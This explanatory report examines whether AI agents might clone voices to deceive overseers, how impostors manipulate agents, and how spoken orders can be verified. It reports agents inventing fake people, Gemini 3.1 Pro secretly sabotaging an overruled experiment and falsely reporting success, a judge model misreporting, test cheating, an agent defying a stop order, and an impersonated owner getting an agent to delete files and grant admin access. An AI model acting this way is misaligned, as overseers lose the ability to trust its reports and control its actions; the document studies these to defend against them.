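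Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than it explains the invented people. A request to break into a simulated network doesn't include lying to a volunteer who maintains someone else's software. But human hackers often deceive people to get into a system, so an agent told to act as a cybersecurity expert might treat deception as part of the job. An agent that pays invoices has no such reason to deceive, so it is risky to apply AISI's finding to ordinary office work without evidence from tasks unrelated to hacking.

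### Misleading the people they work for

Some of that evidence comes from simulated workplaces. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for situations in which agents would act against their users. In one, an agent is the main research assistant on a fictional AI project, and the project's leader has overruled its objection to an experiment. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

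Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. In one of those runs, it secretly made a change that left the experiment with no real effect, then reported that everything had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project's leader asked directly whether anyone had altered anything. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, concealed its interference once. The other ten models never concealed interference in a combined 200 runs, though most sometimes overrode the team's decision and said so.

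Twenty runs per model are too few for precise rates. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for hidden interference runs from about 34% to 74%. A model with no such cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario until it produced interesting failures, partly by testing it on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved differently than it would in a real office. Lynch and colleagues call the results early warning signs and do not claim to measure real-world risk.

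In another experiment, the researchers asked models to judge whether a second model had followed its instructions. The second model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct answer was no. When told that answering no would help train future models not to refuse, Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrongly answered yes in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When told instead that answering yes would discourage refusals, it wrongly answered yes in 16.7% of attempts.

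Part of that 85.6% may come from a loosely worded question, since refusing a harmful request could count as complying with some higher rule. Under a stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer only 6.7% of the time and mostly declined to answer. But even with an explicit option to decline, several Claude models sometimes gave the wrong answer. Overseers often rely on one AI system to check another, and an inaccurate report from the checker could hide what happened.

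METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects cases from outside such staged scenarios. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of the 44, the agent both went beyond its task and used some form of deception, and in 5 of the 44 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and believes most of those 24 happened in real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

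The catalogue cannot show how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the most interesting incidents from its own tests and depends on companies to report the rest. Its severity scores also need some caution, since METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade incidents within each level of severity. Opus 4.7 was among the models that misjudged refusals in the Lynch experiment, although the prompt in that experiment gave it a motive. More reassuringly, no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

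Newer models have not obviously improved. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Cheating here meant exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. An agent that cheats misleads its evaluator about what it can do, but it doesn't necessarily lie, and it is not posing as the evaluator.

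### No documented case of a cloned overseer

No case discussed here combines an imitated voice with an intent to deceive. GPT-4o imitated voices by accident, with no one to deceive, while the AISI incident was closer in purpose but involved text and invented people. AISI's account of that incident doesn't mention a cloned voice, and neither does METR's summary of its catalogue.

It may still have happened without becoming publicly known. A listener fooled by an imitation would believe they had spoken to the overseer, and most telephone calls are not recorded. Companies may also keep an incident private. Even AISI, whose job is to look for such behaviour, took three days to discover its agents' activity, and it is now checking past tests for cases it may have missed.

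The absence of reported cases is some evidence that agents whose logs are reviewed have not cloned a voice to make a call. To do so, an agent would normally have to find a recording, run some software and connect to a telephone service. Each step would probably appear in the log, and reviewers would have a good chance of noticing. The absence is much weaker evidence about agents whose logs nobody reads.

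### What an agent would need

Suppose the company's AI payments agent has to pay an urgent invoice that exceeds its limit. The accounts manager who must approve it is away, but a colleague in the finance office can release the money if the manager phones to ask for it. To fake that call, the agent would need a recording of the manager, a way to clone the voice, a phone line and a goal that the deception would serve.

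A recording of the person's voice would probably be the easiest to get. Cloning software needs only a few seconds of speech to produce a resemblance, and a company's files may contain recorded meetings and voicemails. A manager who talks to the agent through a speech-to-speech model supplies a sample during ordinary work. In the AISI incident, the agent looked up information about the maintainers without being told to. But that information was written, so it is an inference that an agent would also look for recordings.

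Voice-cloning software is widely available, and a capable agent with internet access might be able to install and run it. AISI's agents had internet access so that they could download tools, but none is reported to have downloaded one for cloning voices. A model can also have the ability built in, as GPT-4o does, in which case the agent would have to get past safeguards such as OpenAI's classifier.

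Getting a telephone line is a bigger obstacle, because an agent might have to open an account, pay for it and prove its identity. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside internet services during AISI's test, so an agent may be able to do some of this. Many agents will be given a line by companies that want them to ring suppliers. The ViKing experiments showed that an automated system can hold a fraudulent conversation by phone, but researchers built that system to do so. An agent could also avoid the conversation by leaving a voice message.

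The best evidence concerns why an agent might go behind its overseer's back. AISI's agent deceived people to finish a task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hid what it had done because it objected to an experiment. In another of Lynch's simulations, GPT-5.5 found evidence that a company's founder was misleading investors. In one run it warned the investors while the founder was away, although he had told it to stop acting. An agent's motive might therefore be convenience, disagreement or even the wish to prevent a fraud. None of these models had to choose between a cloned voice and another form of deception, so these cases don't show whether any of them would have used a cloned voice.

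Until recently, the models that could talk and the agents that could carry out long tasks were mostly different systems. GPT-4o could copy a voice in 2024, but it failed all 100 of its trials at acquiring resources and copying itself, even though testers had given it tools. AISI's agents worked for many hours in 2026, but in writing. The two kinds of system are now converging. In May, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced a voice model that the company said could handle harder requests. The model was part of a set meant for building products that "take action in real time."

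### Should anyone expect the combination?

The argument for expecting agents to impersonate real people is that they have already crossed what looks like the harder boundary. An agent that will invent a reviewer to influence a human approver has shown that it may treat the approver as an obstacle. Copying a real person is a further step, but a real person can have authority that an invented one lacks. A finance office has no reason to release a payment for a stranger, even if many other strangers vouch for the request. As agents take on more work that requires a person's approval, more of them will be in situations where imitating the right person's voice would help them get it.

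However, a cloned voice is usually a roundabout way to deceive someone. An agent that can write to the finance office could forge a message from the manager or report that the manager had agreed. Either would take fewer steps and leave fewer traces than a call. A clone is useful mainly when a human insists on hearing the manager or when software checks the sound of the voice.

Inventing a person also has an advantage over imitating a real one, because there is no real person to contact. An agent that imitates the accounts manager risks exposure when the real manager returns or the finance office calls back to confirm. The agent might not weigh that risk sensibly. AISI's agent persisted after a stranger had publicly called its code malware. But an agent that plans ahead would have a reason to prefer a false written report, which could pass for an honest mistake.

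A simple calculation shows why both arguments can be right. Let *A* be the event that an agent has everything it needs for the call, *D* that it decides to deceive someone about an approval, and *V* that it uses a cloned voice to do so. The probability that all three occur in one task is:

$$P(A, D, V) = P(A) \times P(D \mid A) \times P(V \mid A, D)$$

If these were 1%, 0.1% and 1%, the result would be 1 in 10 million. An individual company could reasonably worry about other things first, but a billion tasks would produce about 100 cases. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The first figure is likely to rise as companies give agents telephones and voices, while the last may stay low as long as written lies work just as well.

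Researchers could measure the last two in a simulated office by giving an agent a voice tool, a telephone, an absent overseer and a colleague who accepts spoken approvals. They would also need to give the agent an honest option, such as waiting for the overseer to return, and a simpler lie, such as forging an email. If no agent cloned the overseer's voice in 300 runs, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate in that scenario was below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no cases, and the result would still apply only to the models tested and the simulated office.

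## Can an impostor's voice give orders to an AI system?

In tests, impostors have got AI agents to reveal private data, delete files and hand over control of themselves. They did this without a cloned voice, sometimes using only a false name or a persuasive story. It is still unknown whether a clone of an overseer's voice would work better than a stranger's voice.

### An instruction is not a credential

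An instruction tells a system what someone wants. A credential, such as a password or a key stored on a phone, is something the system can check to establish who is asking or what they are allowed to do. A caller who tells a payments agent that she is the director and wants an invoice paid has given it an instruction and a claim about herself, but no credential.

Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data. A banking website has a box for the password, and nothing a customer types in the payment reference will log them in. A language model, however, receives the company's rules, the caller's words and any forwarded emails as one sequence of tokens. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue that the model therefore cannot reliably authenticate an instruction, and that this is a structural feature rather than a fixable bug.

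The model has to infer authority from clues such as a name, a confident tone or knowledge of the company's affairs. It is probably right most of the time, because most people who talk like the director's colleagues are colleagues. But the person making the claim also supplies the clues, so an impostor who supplies the right ones can pass as a colleague without breaking into anything.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of attacks on voice agents, express the problem formally. From a sound and its context, *c*, the agent estimates who is speaking, *ŝ*, and whom they are addressing, *d̂*. A policy, *P*, then permits an operation, *u*, by returning 1, or forbids it by returning 0:

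$$\hat{a} = P(\hat{s}, \hat{d}, u, c) \qquad a^* = P(s^*, d^*, u, c)$$

The starred symbols stand for the true speaker, the true addressee and the decision the policy would give if the agent knew both. Security fails when *â* is 1 and *a*\* is 0. A cloned voice can corrupt *ŝ*, and background conversation can corrupt *d̂* if the agent takes a remark between two colleagues as an order. *P* is a fixed rule in the formula, but in many agents the language model also interprets the rules, so a persuasive caller may change the policy as well as the estimate of who is calling.

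### Calls to a simulated bank

Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested voice agents in three simulated workplaces: a bank's call centre, an IT help desk and a logistics dispatch office. They built the agents on seven speech models from the GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen families. The impostor was another AI model with a synthetic voice, and it could adapt its approach over up to ten turns of conversation. It made 50 attempts at each type of attack on each model, ten as each of five characters, including an impatient customer and someone who claimed to work for the company. A language model then judged from the transcripts which attacks had succeeded.

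The agents did not check callers' voices. The bank's agent, for example, asked for a telephone number and the answer to a security question. In one type of attack, the caller lacked the right answers and tried to get service anyway. In the others, the caller could log in properly but then tried to extract private data, gain extra powers, plant false information or waste the agent's time on unrelated tasks.

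Li and colleagues ran the attacks under two arrangements. In one, the agent could read the customer records directly. In the other, it could only query separate software that held them. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models.

| Aim of the attack | Agent reads the records | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
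| Extract private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gain extra powers | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Plant false information | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Waste the agent's time | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The zeros are the most useful result. An agent that can see the correct security answer can excuse a caller from giving it, or reveal what the record contains. An agent that can't see the record has much less to reveal. The other attacks mostly exploited things the agent could do without seeing the records, so restricting its view of them did not stop those attacks.

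The exact percentages are less reliable. With 50 attempts, every success rate should be a multiple of 2%, but GPT-4o's rate for the identity check is 10.4%, which would be 5.2 calls. The published rates must come from more calls, or from averaging that the paper does not explain. The paper's text also gives a rate of 20.8% for the identity check, although the highest in its table is 18.0%.

The test set-up may have made the agents unusually likely to comply. The bank agent's instructions barred it from refusing help or sending customers elsewhere, a rule a cautious bank would be unlikely to set. Its tool for raising credit limits could approve requests automatically during testing, so some of the "extra powers" may be due more to the tool than to the model. All seven models also date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

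In a smaller trial, three people replaced the AI model as callers to agents that could read the records. They got past the identity check more often than the AI caller had, whichever model the agent used, and the average success rate rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. Their results for the other attacks were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest that people are better at improvising when an agent asks them to prove who they are. This is plausible, but three callers are too few to show how well people in general would do, and one unusually good talker could account for the difference.

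### Claiming to be the owner

*Agents of Chaos* describes a test closer to the impersonation of an overseer. Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner who had set it up and controlled it. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, using only text.

One researcher changed their display name to that of Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash. In a conversation where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, it noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again. But in a new private conversation, Ash had no record of the earlier refusals and accepted the researcher as Chris, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages. It then deleted its memory and settings files and gave the impostor administrative access.

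In a later test, a researcher again posed as Chris and told Ash to spread a defamatory warning about a named person. Ash emailed the warning to its contacts, and within minutes several of them asked what was going on.

Impostors did not always have to claim to be the owner. When another researcher said he was short of time, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. A perfect check of the owner's identity would not have prevented this, because Ash also acted on requests from someone who wasn't the owner.

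The agents also resisted many attempts. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake commands and labels that claimed special authority. Two others, Doug and Mira, refused to believe an email from someone claiming to be an owner, who said that a thief had taken over his Discord account. They were right, but they checked by asking that same Discord account, and a thief could have answered from it too. A voice agent would make the same mistake if it asked a suspicious caller to confirm, on the same call, that she was the director.

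These individual cases do not show how often such an impersonation would work. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded. The team had also ignored the software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. That should help on Discord, though the model would still have to check the ID, and someone who had stolen the owner's account would pass.

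### "The director" wants a payment released

Suppose staff can phone a company's AI payments agent. A caller who gives the director's name asks it to send £40,000 to a supplier today. The company's rules require the accounts manager to approve any payment above £10,000.

In one version of the system, the rule is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and its payment tool will send any amount. The model has to judge whether the caller is the director and whether a director may overrule the accounts manager. The caller knows the supplier's name and sounds impatient. If the model gets both judgements wrong, it sends the money. If the caller really is the director, misjudging her authority is enough to break the rule.

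An impostor who fails can also ring back. In *Aegis*, the model that best resisted attacks on the identity check while it could read the records still failed 9.2% of the time. Suppose the payments agent does equally well and that each call is independent. The chance of at least one success in ten calls is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.092)^{10} \approx 62\%$$

In the other version, the agent can prepare a payment but cannot release it. Separate payment software releases anything above £10,000 only if the accounts manager has logged in and approved that amount for that supplier. If a caller persuades the model to request immediate payment, the software still requires that approval, however many times the person calls and even if they really are a director.

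Better caller identification would not remove the need for this. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 202 written commands for a car's voice assistant. They told the models each speaker's role, whether the car had authenticated the speaker, the state of the car and which functions were available. The models had to choose one of seven responses, such as carrying out the command, refusing it or asking for confirmation.

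In 161 cases, carrying out the command was the wrong choice. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.6 Flash each made that choice twice, Gemini 3.1 Pro three times, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, 22 times. The models had correct information about the speaker, so these errors were not failures to recognise a voice.

With general safety advice, the smallest model tested never wrongly carried out a command, but it also refused all 41 commands it should have obeyed. Detailed rules cut those refusals to 17 but led to six wrong executions. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software must check permissions and the state of the vehicle before any function runs. Their scenarios were few and deliberately varied, so the error rates do not predict how often a real car would obey the wrong person, though even a rare error could matter if the command unlocks the doors.

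A model can also refuse a harmful request in its reply but still send the forbidden command to a tool, according to research cited by Wang, Kang and colleagues. Someone who read only the conversation would think the system had worked.

The payment software must identify the agent making a request. *AI Identity* describes credentials that bind an agent to the person or organisation that owns it, so that investigators can trace its actions to a human. These would stop an unknown agent from using the company's payment system, but they would not expose the false director, because the company's own agent would present the same valid credential whoever had persuaded it to act. The accounts manager's approval therefore needs its own evidence, such as a signed order or a check through a second channel.

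Separate permissions leave some risks. The caller might still persuade the agent to make a payment below the limit, or to reveal what the company owes its suppliers. False details in a payment request could mislead the accounts manager into giving a real approval. An impostor could also bypass the agent and telephone the accounts manager.

The rule can also delay honest users. If the accounts manager is ill, an urgent payment has to wait unless the company has authorized someone else to approve it. A company could let the agent waive the rule in emergencies, but the model would then have to judge what counts as an emergency, and an impostor could claim to have one.

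### What would a cloned voice add?

The nearest test is in *AudioTrust* (2025), a set of safety tests for AI models that take in sound. The researchers played each model cloned voices giving the correct passphrase and counted how often it rejected them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 10.5%, GPT-4o Audio 83.5% and Qwen2-Audio 92.5%. Stricter instructions made all the models more resistant.

It is unclear from these figures how much the voice contributed, because the main results do not include tests in which a stranger gave the same passphrase in an ordinary voice or the genuine user gave it. Qwen2-Audio may have been good at detecting clones, or it may have rejected nearly everyone. Gemini may have mistaken the clones for the real speaker, or it may have checked only the passphrase, in which case any stranger who knew it would have done as well.

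The missing number is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{agent obeys} \mid \text{cloned voice}) - P(\text{agent obeys} \mid \text{stranger's voice})$$

The caller has to word the request identically in both cases. Δ should be zero for an agent that receives only a transcript, provided the transcripts are equally accurate, but it could be large for an agent that relies on speaker verification.

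Speech-to-speech models without a separate voice check are the hardest to predict. A model with no sample of the director's voice can't compare it with the caller's, so a clone of her voice should work about as well as any other voice that sounds confident and roughly the right age. If the director spoke earlier in the same conversation, or the model has a stored recording of her, it might treat a matching voice as evidence of identity. These are inferences from how such systems work, and different models may use the sound of a voice differently.

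An experiment could settle the question for a particular agent fairly easily. Researchers would compare how the agent responds to identical requests from the overseer, a clone of the overseer's voice and a stranger, with and without a separate permission check. They would need about 200 calls in each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in obedience from 10% to 20%. Software could make nearly all of these calls, and researchers would not have to frighten volunteers with fake calls from relatives.

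Wang, Kang and colleagues found few studies that test identity, authority and the resulting action together, and they describe the effects of voice impersonation on agents' later actions as underexplored. None of the studies discussed here documents a real case of a criminal using a cloned voice to command somebody else's AI agent. If it has happened, the agent's log might show only what looks like an ordinary request from the director.

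## How can a spoken order be verified?

Someone who receives an order by telephone can verify it in ways that don't depend on how the caller sounds. They can call back on a known number, ask for a code word, ask a question only the real person could answer, or get a second person's approval. Software can also require a digital signature. Most of these checks help establish who gave the order, but not whether that person has the authority to give it.

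### Calling back

An accounts manager who gets a spoken payment order from the director can check it by hanging up and calling back on the director's number in the staff directory. Caller-ID spoofing does not redirect calls made to the real number, so the manager should reach the director's own phone. If the person who answers confirms the order, the manager knows that whoever controls that phone wants the payment made.

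If an employee calls the director back on the number listed in the directory, the person who answers is probably the director. But a thief may have stolen her phone, or persuaded the telephone company to move her number to another SIM card, and could then answer in the same cloned voice. An impostor may also have got someone to change the directory beforehand, so any change of number needs to be verified separately.

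A call-back takes a few minutes if the director answers, but it can delay a genuine payment by a day if she is travelling. Some of the older adults interviewed for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) similarly worried that checking a story with relatives would be useless if they couldn't reach them immediately. Ignoring all unknown callers didn't solve the problem, because participants had missed urgent medical notifications that way.

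### When two checks are really one

Suppose a clone convinces the listener 90% of the time, and the impostor controls the second channel 1% of the time. Let *V* be the event that the voice convinces and *C* the event that the impostor controls the channel. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen is:

$$P(V, C) = P(V) \times P(C) = 0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.009$$

The fraud succeeds in 0.9% of attempts. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a modest second check can prevent more fraud than getting better at recognizing fake voices. Independence means that an impostor with a convincing voice is no more likely to control the channel. Without independence, the second factor has to be *P*(*C* | *V*), the probability that the impostor controls the channel given that the voice has convinced the listener.

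If the manager calls back on a number the caller gave, the impostor always controls the second channel, so *P*(*C* | *V*) is 1 and the fraud succeeds in 90% of attempts. The call-back gives no protection and only makes the manager more confident that the order is real.

Occasional lapses also do a lot of damage. The table assumes that an impostor who controls the channel always gets the order confirmed.

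| What staff do after a convincing call | Chance that the second check fails | Chance that the fraud succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Always call the number in the directory | 1% | 0.9% |
| Use the caller's number one time in ten | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Skip the check one time in five | 20.8% | 18.7% |
| Always use the caller's number | 100% | 90% |

An impostor can also choose whom to imitate. The 1% may be a fair average for the company's executives, but a criminal who has taken over one executive's phone will clone that executive's voice.

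### What caller-ID authentication vouches for

Tu and colleagues concluded from their phishing calls that authenticated caller ID was likely to be an important countermeasure. A US federal regulation, eCFR's *Caller ID authentication*, required telephone companies to use the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with some exceptions.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how telephone companies authenticate calls. The caller's company attaches a digitally signed record to the call. The record contains the caller's number, the company's name and a grade. An A means the company put the call on the network, knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means the company knows the customer but has not verified that right. A company gives a C when it has no relationship with the caller, as when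 it passes on a call from abroad. The recipient's telephone company then checks the record with a public key and can consider the grade when deciding whether to block or label the call.

This process does not examine the speech. An impostor who legitimately rents a line and talks in the director's voice can properly receive an A, and so can someone who picks up the director's desk phone.

The grades can also be wrong. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, relying on its customer's general assurance about the numbers the customer used. The FCC (2024) proposed a fine and accused Lingo of making no effort to check. It also said the A grades had made other companies less likely to detect the spoofing.

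According to figures that the FCC quotes from Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, 48% of illegal calls carry an A. This doesn't mean that 48% of A-graded calls are illegal, and some illegal callers have the right to use their numbers. A study by the American Bankers Association, which is more relevant to spoofing, found that more than half of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers had received an A or a B. A B doesn't mean that the number is genuine, so not all of those grades were errors.

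Many calls arrive with no grade. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, published by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, reports that only 44.4% of calls were still signed when they reached the recipient's telephone company. TransNexus believes this is because older parts of the network do not use internet technology.

The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that STIR/SHAKEN does not tell people who is calling, and proposes that phones display verified names. In Australia, telephone companies must already replace an unregistered sender name on a text message with the word "Unverified". *BVI* (2026), a paper about verifying callers, points out that Australia has no equivalent for voice calls, and that a verified name on the screen stops helping once the recipient answers. Verified names would help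 a customer who gets a call from "the bank", but they would help an accounts manager less, because a call from the company's own number could come from anyone in the building.

### Code words and personal questions

A code word shows that the caller knows a secret. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, describes a participant whose neighbour lost $15,000 after a fake call about a family emergency. The participant believed AI had produced the voice, and their family then agreed on code words without any official guidance.

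Anyone who overhears a spoken code word or obtains a recording of it can use it later, so a family should replace the word after using it. Whoever receives the call should never say the word first or give hints. PhoneArena's *How to protect yourself from AI-created deepfake audio scams involving your children* recommends a separate word for each relative, which would limit the damage from a leak.

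The real person may also forget the word in a real emergency, which is why a PhoneArena reader called the idea "the most idiotic and cynical advice ever". A frightened teenager might well forget it, and a family that treats a wrong answer as proof of fraud could then abandon someone who needs help. After a wrong answer, the family can instead ring the teenager, a friend who was there or the hospital the caller named, using numbers they look up themselves. If they think someone is in danger, they can also call the police while they check.

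A personal question needs no arrangement in advance, and the caller cannot know what it will be. One participant in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* would ask who else in the family knew about the emergency. The Ferrari executive exposed an impostor by asking about a recent book recommendation.

Good questions concern something recent and private. The name of a first pet may be on social media, and an impostor who has broken into the director's email could answer many questions about her work. A second question adds little if both answers are in the same mailbox. Honest callers can also get their own history wrong, especially when upset, so this check works best for deciding whether to call back, rather than as the only proof.

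### A second person

A second approver can check whether the caller has the authority to give the order, as well as who the caller is. Even if the director really did call, a colleague may notice that she isn't allowed to order the payment or that the invoice doesn't match the goods.

Requiring a second approval from a colleague works only if the colleague verifies the order independently, by calling the director or checking the company's records. If the accounts manager says "the director just called, it's fine" and the colleague approves on that basis, both approvals depend on the manager's impression of the voice.

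The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test created a second account to vouch for its own malicious code. In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026), Zain Javed, chief technology officer of the security company Citation Cyber, argues that any business could face requests that come with "their own supporting cast". He recommends that the second approver have no connection to the request, and that staff slow down when support arrives with the request. His company has an interest in selling security, but his advice costs little and follows from how the agent behaved.

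One maintainer's judgement was enough to stop that agent, but a company that depends on one person has no protection when that person is tired or the story is more convincing. Two-person approval takes more staff time, and people who approve fifty correct requests a day may stop reading them, so it makes most sense for payments that are large or hard to recover.

Employees may also be afraid to question a superior. Calling a director back suggests that the caller might be a fraudster, which is awkward if it really was the director and she was in a hurry. If the company requires a call-back for every large payment, the employee is only following a rule. The chief executive should tell staff in advance that the rule applies to her too, because an impostor with her voice will probably ask for an exception.

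### Has anyone tested this advice?

Official advice on these checks rests mostly on reasoning. WAM's *INTERPOL launches public awareness campaign highlighting risk of AI deepfake scam* (2026) describes a campaign, begun on 19 October, in which Interpol tells people to hang up on unsolicited callers and contact the person the caller claims to be "through a known, verified channel". It also tells them to agree on a safe word or question with family and close friends. According to the Cyprus Mail, police in Cyprus repeated this advice and told people not to use contact details that the caller provides.

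Neither report cites a trial of the advice. The advice is sensible because a clone cannot answer the real person's phone or supply a secret it doesn't have, but this reasoning doesn't show how many frightened people would remember to check or how much fraud the campaign will prevent.

The closest trial tested a general reminder to verify requests. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), four students phoned 48 academic staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, claimed that each person's computer was sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program. Some staff had already received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

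Of the 26 people who did not remember receiving these materials, 12 (46%) ran the program. Only 1 of 11 people (9%) did so a week after receiving them, but 6 of another 11 (55%) did so two weeks after. The researchers concluded that awareness campaigns work only in the short term.

The result is fragile because the groups are so small. The researchers' test gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference between 46% and 9%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.06. The researchers also grouped people by what they remembered, so anyone who had received the leaflet and forgotten it counted as not having received it. This could make the materials look more effective if forgetful people are also less careful. The callers were strangers using their own voices, so the trial provides no evidence about whether people would resist a familiar voice.

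*Psychological manipulation*, a discussion of this work by one of the researchers for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, reports that one round of training is not enough and that repeating the same message doesn't work either. Building the check into the payment software would probably be more reliable than expecting staff to remember a slogan, because nobody could release a large payment without completing the check.

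A polite way out, such as asking for the request by email, may also help. Some people did this with ViKing, but they chose to do so themselves, and cautious people may be more likely to think of it.

### A signed order

A digital signature lets software check an order without anyone judging a voice. The accounts manager has a private key, a secret number that stays on her phone or on a small security device. The payment software has the matching public key, which can check her signatures but cannot make them. If the company's AI payments agent wants to pay a supplier £40,000, the approval works as follows:

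1. The payment software creates a one-time number, which it has never used before, and sends it to the manager's device with the amount, the supplier and the bank account.
2. The device displays these details. The manager reads them, unlocks the device and approves.
3. The device combines the order, the current time and the one-time number into a single message. It then calculates a "hash" of the message, a number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the message gives a different hash.
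4. The device uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends the message and signature back.
5. The payment software calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. It also checks that the time is recent, perhaps within five minutes, and that nobody has used the one-time number. It then releases the payment and marks the number as used.

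One common method, called RSA, can be written in simplified form. Let *m* be the order, *t* the time, *r* the one-time number and *H* the function that produces the hash. The private key is *d*, the public key consists of *e* and *N*, and "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*:

$$h = H(m, t, r) \qquad s = h^{d} \bmod N \qquad \text{accept only if } s^{e} \bmod N = h$$

Suppose *N* is 33, *e* is 3, *d* is 7 and the hash is 4. The signature is 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16. The software calculates 16³ mod 33, gets 4 and accepts the signature. If someone changes the order so that the hash becomes 5, the signature 16 no longer matches. Anyone could work out the private key from an *N* of 33, but real systems typically use an *N* of more than 600 digits, and no practical method is known for working out the key from a number that large on ordinary computers.

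An impostor who records the manager saying "I approve the payment" can play the recording again for a different payment, but can't reuse a signed approval this way. If the impostor sends a copy the next day, the signature is still mathematically correct, but the software rejects the copy because the one-time number has been used and the time stamp is a day old. Changing either of them changes the hash, so the old signature fails, and the impostor can't make a new one without the private key. The time stamp also helps if the impostor intercepts an approval before it arrives, because the approval soon expires even though its one-time number is unused.

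The signature proves that someone who could unlock the manager's device recently approved those exact details, but not that the manager had good reasons to approve them. A clone of the director's voice could still persuade her to sign, and malicious software on her phone could show her one payment while signing another. The payment software also has to check that her key is authorized to approve that amount.

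The company must issue devices, cancel stolen keys and replace lost ones. An impostor who can't forge a signature may call the IT help desk in the manager's voice and ask for a new device, so the company should require at least as much proof to replace a key as to approve a large payment. The approval screen must work for everyone who has to use it. Several participants in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* relied on the telephone to deal with the US Social Security Administration, and one pointed out that visual checks were inaccessible while voice checks were becoming unsafe.

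### Should stopping need less proof than approving?

Suppose someone who sounds like the accounts manager phones the finance office and says the payments agent must stop immediately. The staff could pause the agent at once or insist on proof first.

The main argument for pausing at once is that a mistaken pause usually costs much less than a mistaken payment. Let *p* be the probability that the order is genuine, *F* the cost of obeying a false order and *G* the cost of not obeying a genuine one. Obeying is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pG*, which means:

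$$p > \frac{F}{F + G}$$

Suppose a needless pause costs £200 in delays and a genuine warning would prevent a wrong payment of £40,000. Staff should then pause the agent whenever the chance that the order is genuine exceeds 200 / 40,200, or about 0.5%. Before acting on an order to approve a payment, they should be more than 99.5% sure it is genuine, because obeying a false order loses £40,000 while delaying a genuine one costs £200. A strict check on orders to stop the agent could also fail when the company most needs to stop it, for instance if the manager has lost her device.

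The argument for equal proof is that impostors can profit from a false stop. They could halt an agent that screens payments for fraud, then send the payments it would have caught. They could also stop the payments agent and ask staff to pay a supplier by hand because "the system is down". After several false stops, staff might start ignoring genuine orders to stop. And if an AI system helps to run a hospital ward or a power network, an unnecessary halt could injure people. If obeying a false stop would do as much harm as ignoring a genuine one, the threshold for obeying rises from 0.5% to 50%.

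The case for making the payments agent easy to pause is stronger, provided that pausing it does not open another route for payments. Most of the danger comes from what staff do after the pause, so the company can require full proof before anyone restarts the agent or works around it. Where a sudden halt would be dangerous, an easy stop should hand control to a person or switch the system to a safe mode. These recommendations come from weighing the possible harms, not from trials of such rules.

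The company could then handle spoken orders like this:

1. If a caller orders a stop, any member of the finance staff can pause the agent, using a control that the agent cannot change. Unpaid invoices stay in the queue, and nobody pays them another way.
2. The staff member hangs up and calls the accounts manager on the number in the directory. If she did not give the order, the company investigates before restarting the agent.
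3. An order to approve a payment, restart the agent or raise its limit takes effect only when the software receives a signature from someone with permission to give that order. The agent has no access to the private keys, and its report that somebody has approved does not count.
4. For the largest payments, a second person whom the company named in advance checks the invoice and signs separately.
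5. The same rules apply to the chief executive. If the accounts manager doesn't answer, a named deputy can act within the same limits. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the agent stays paused and the supplier has to wait.

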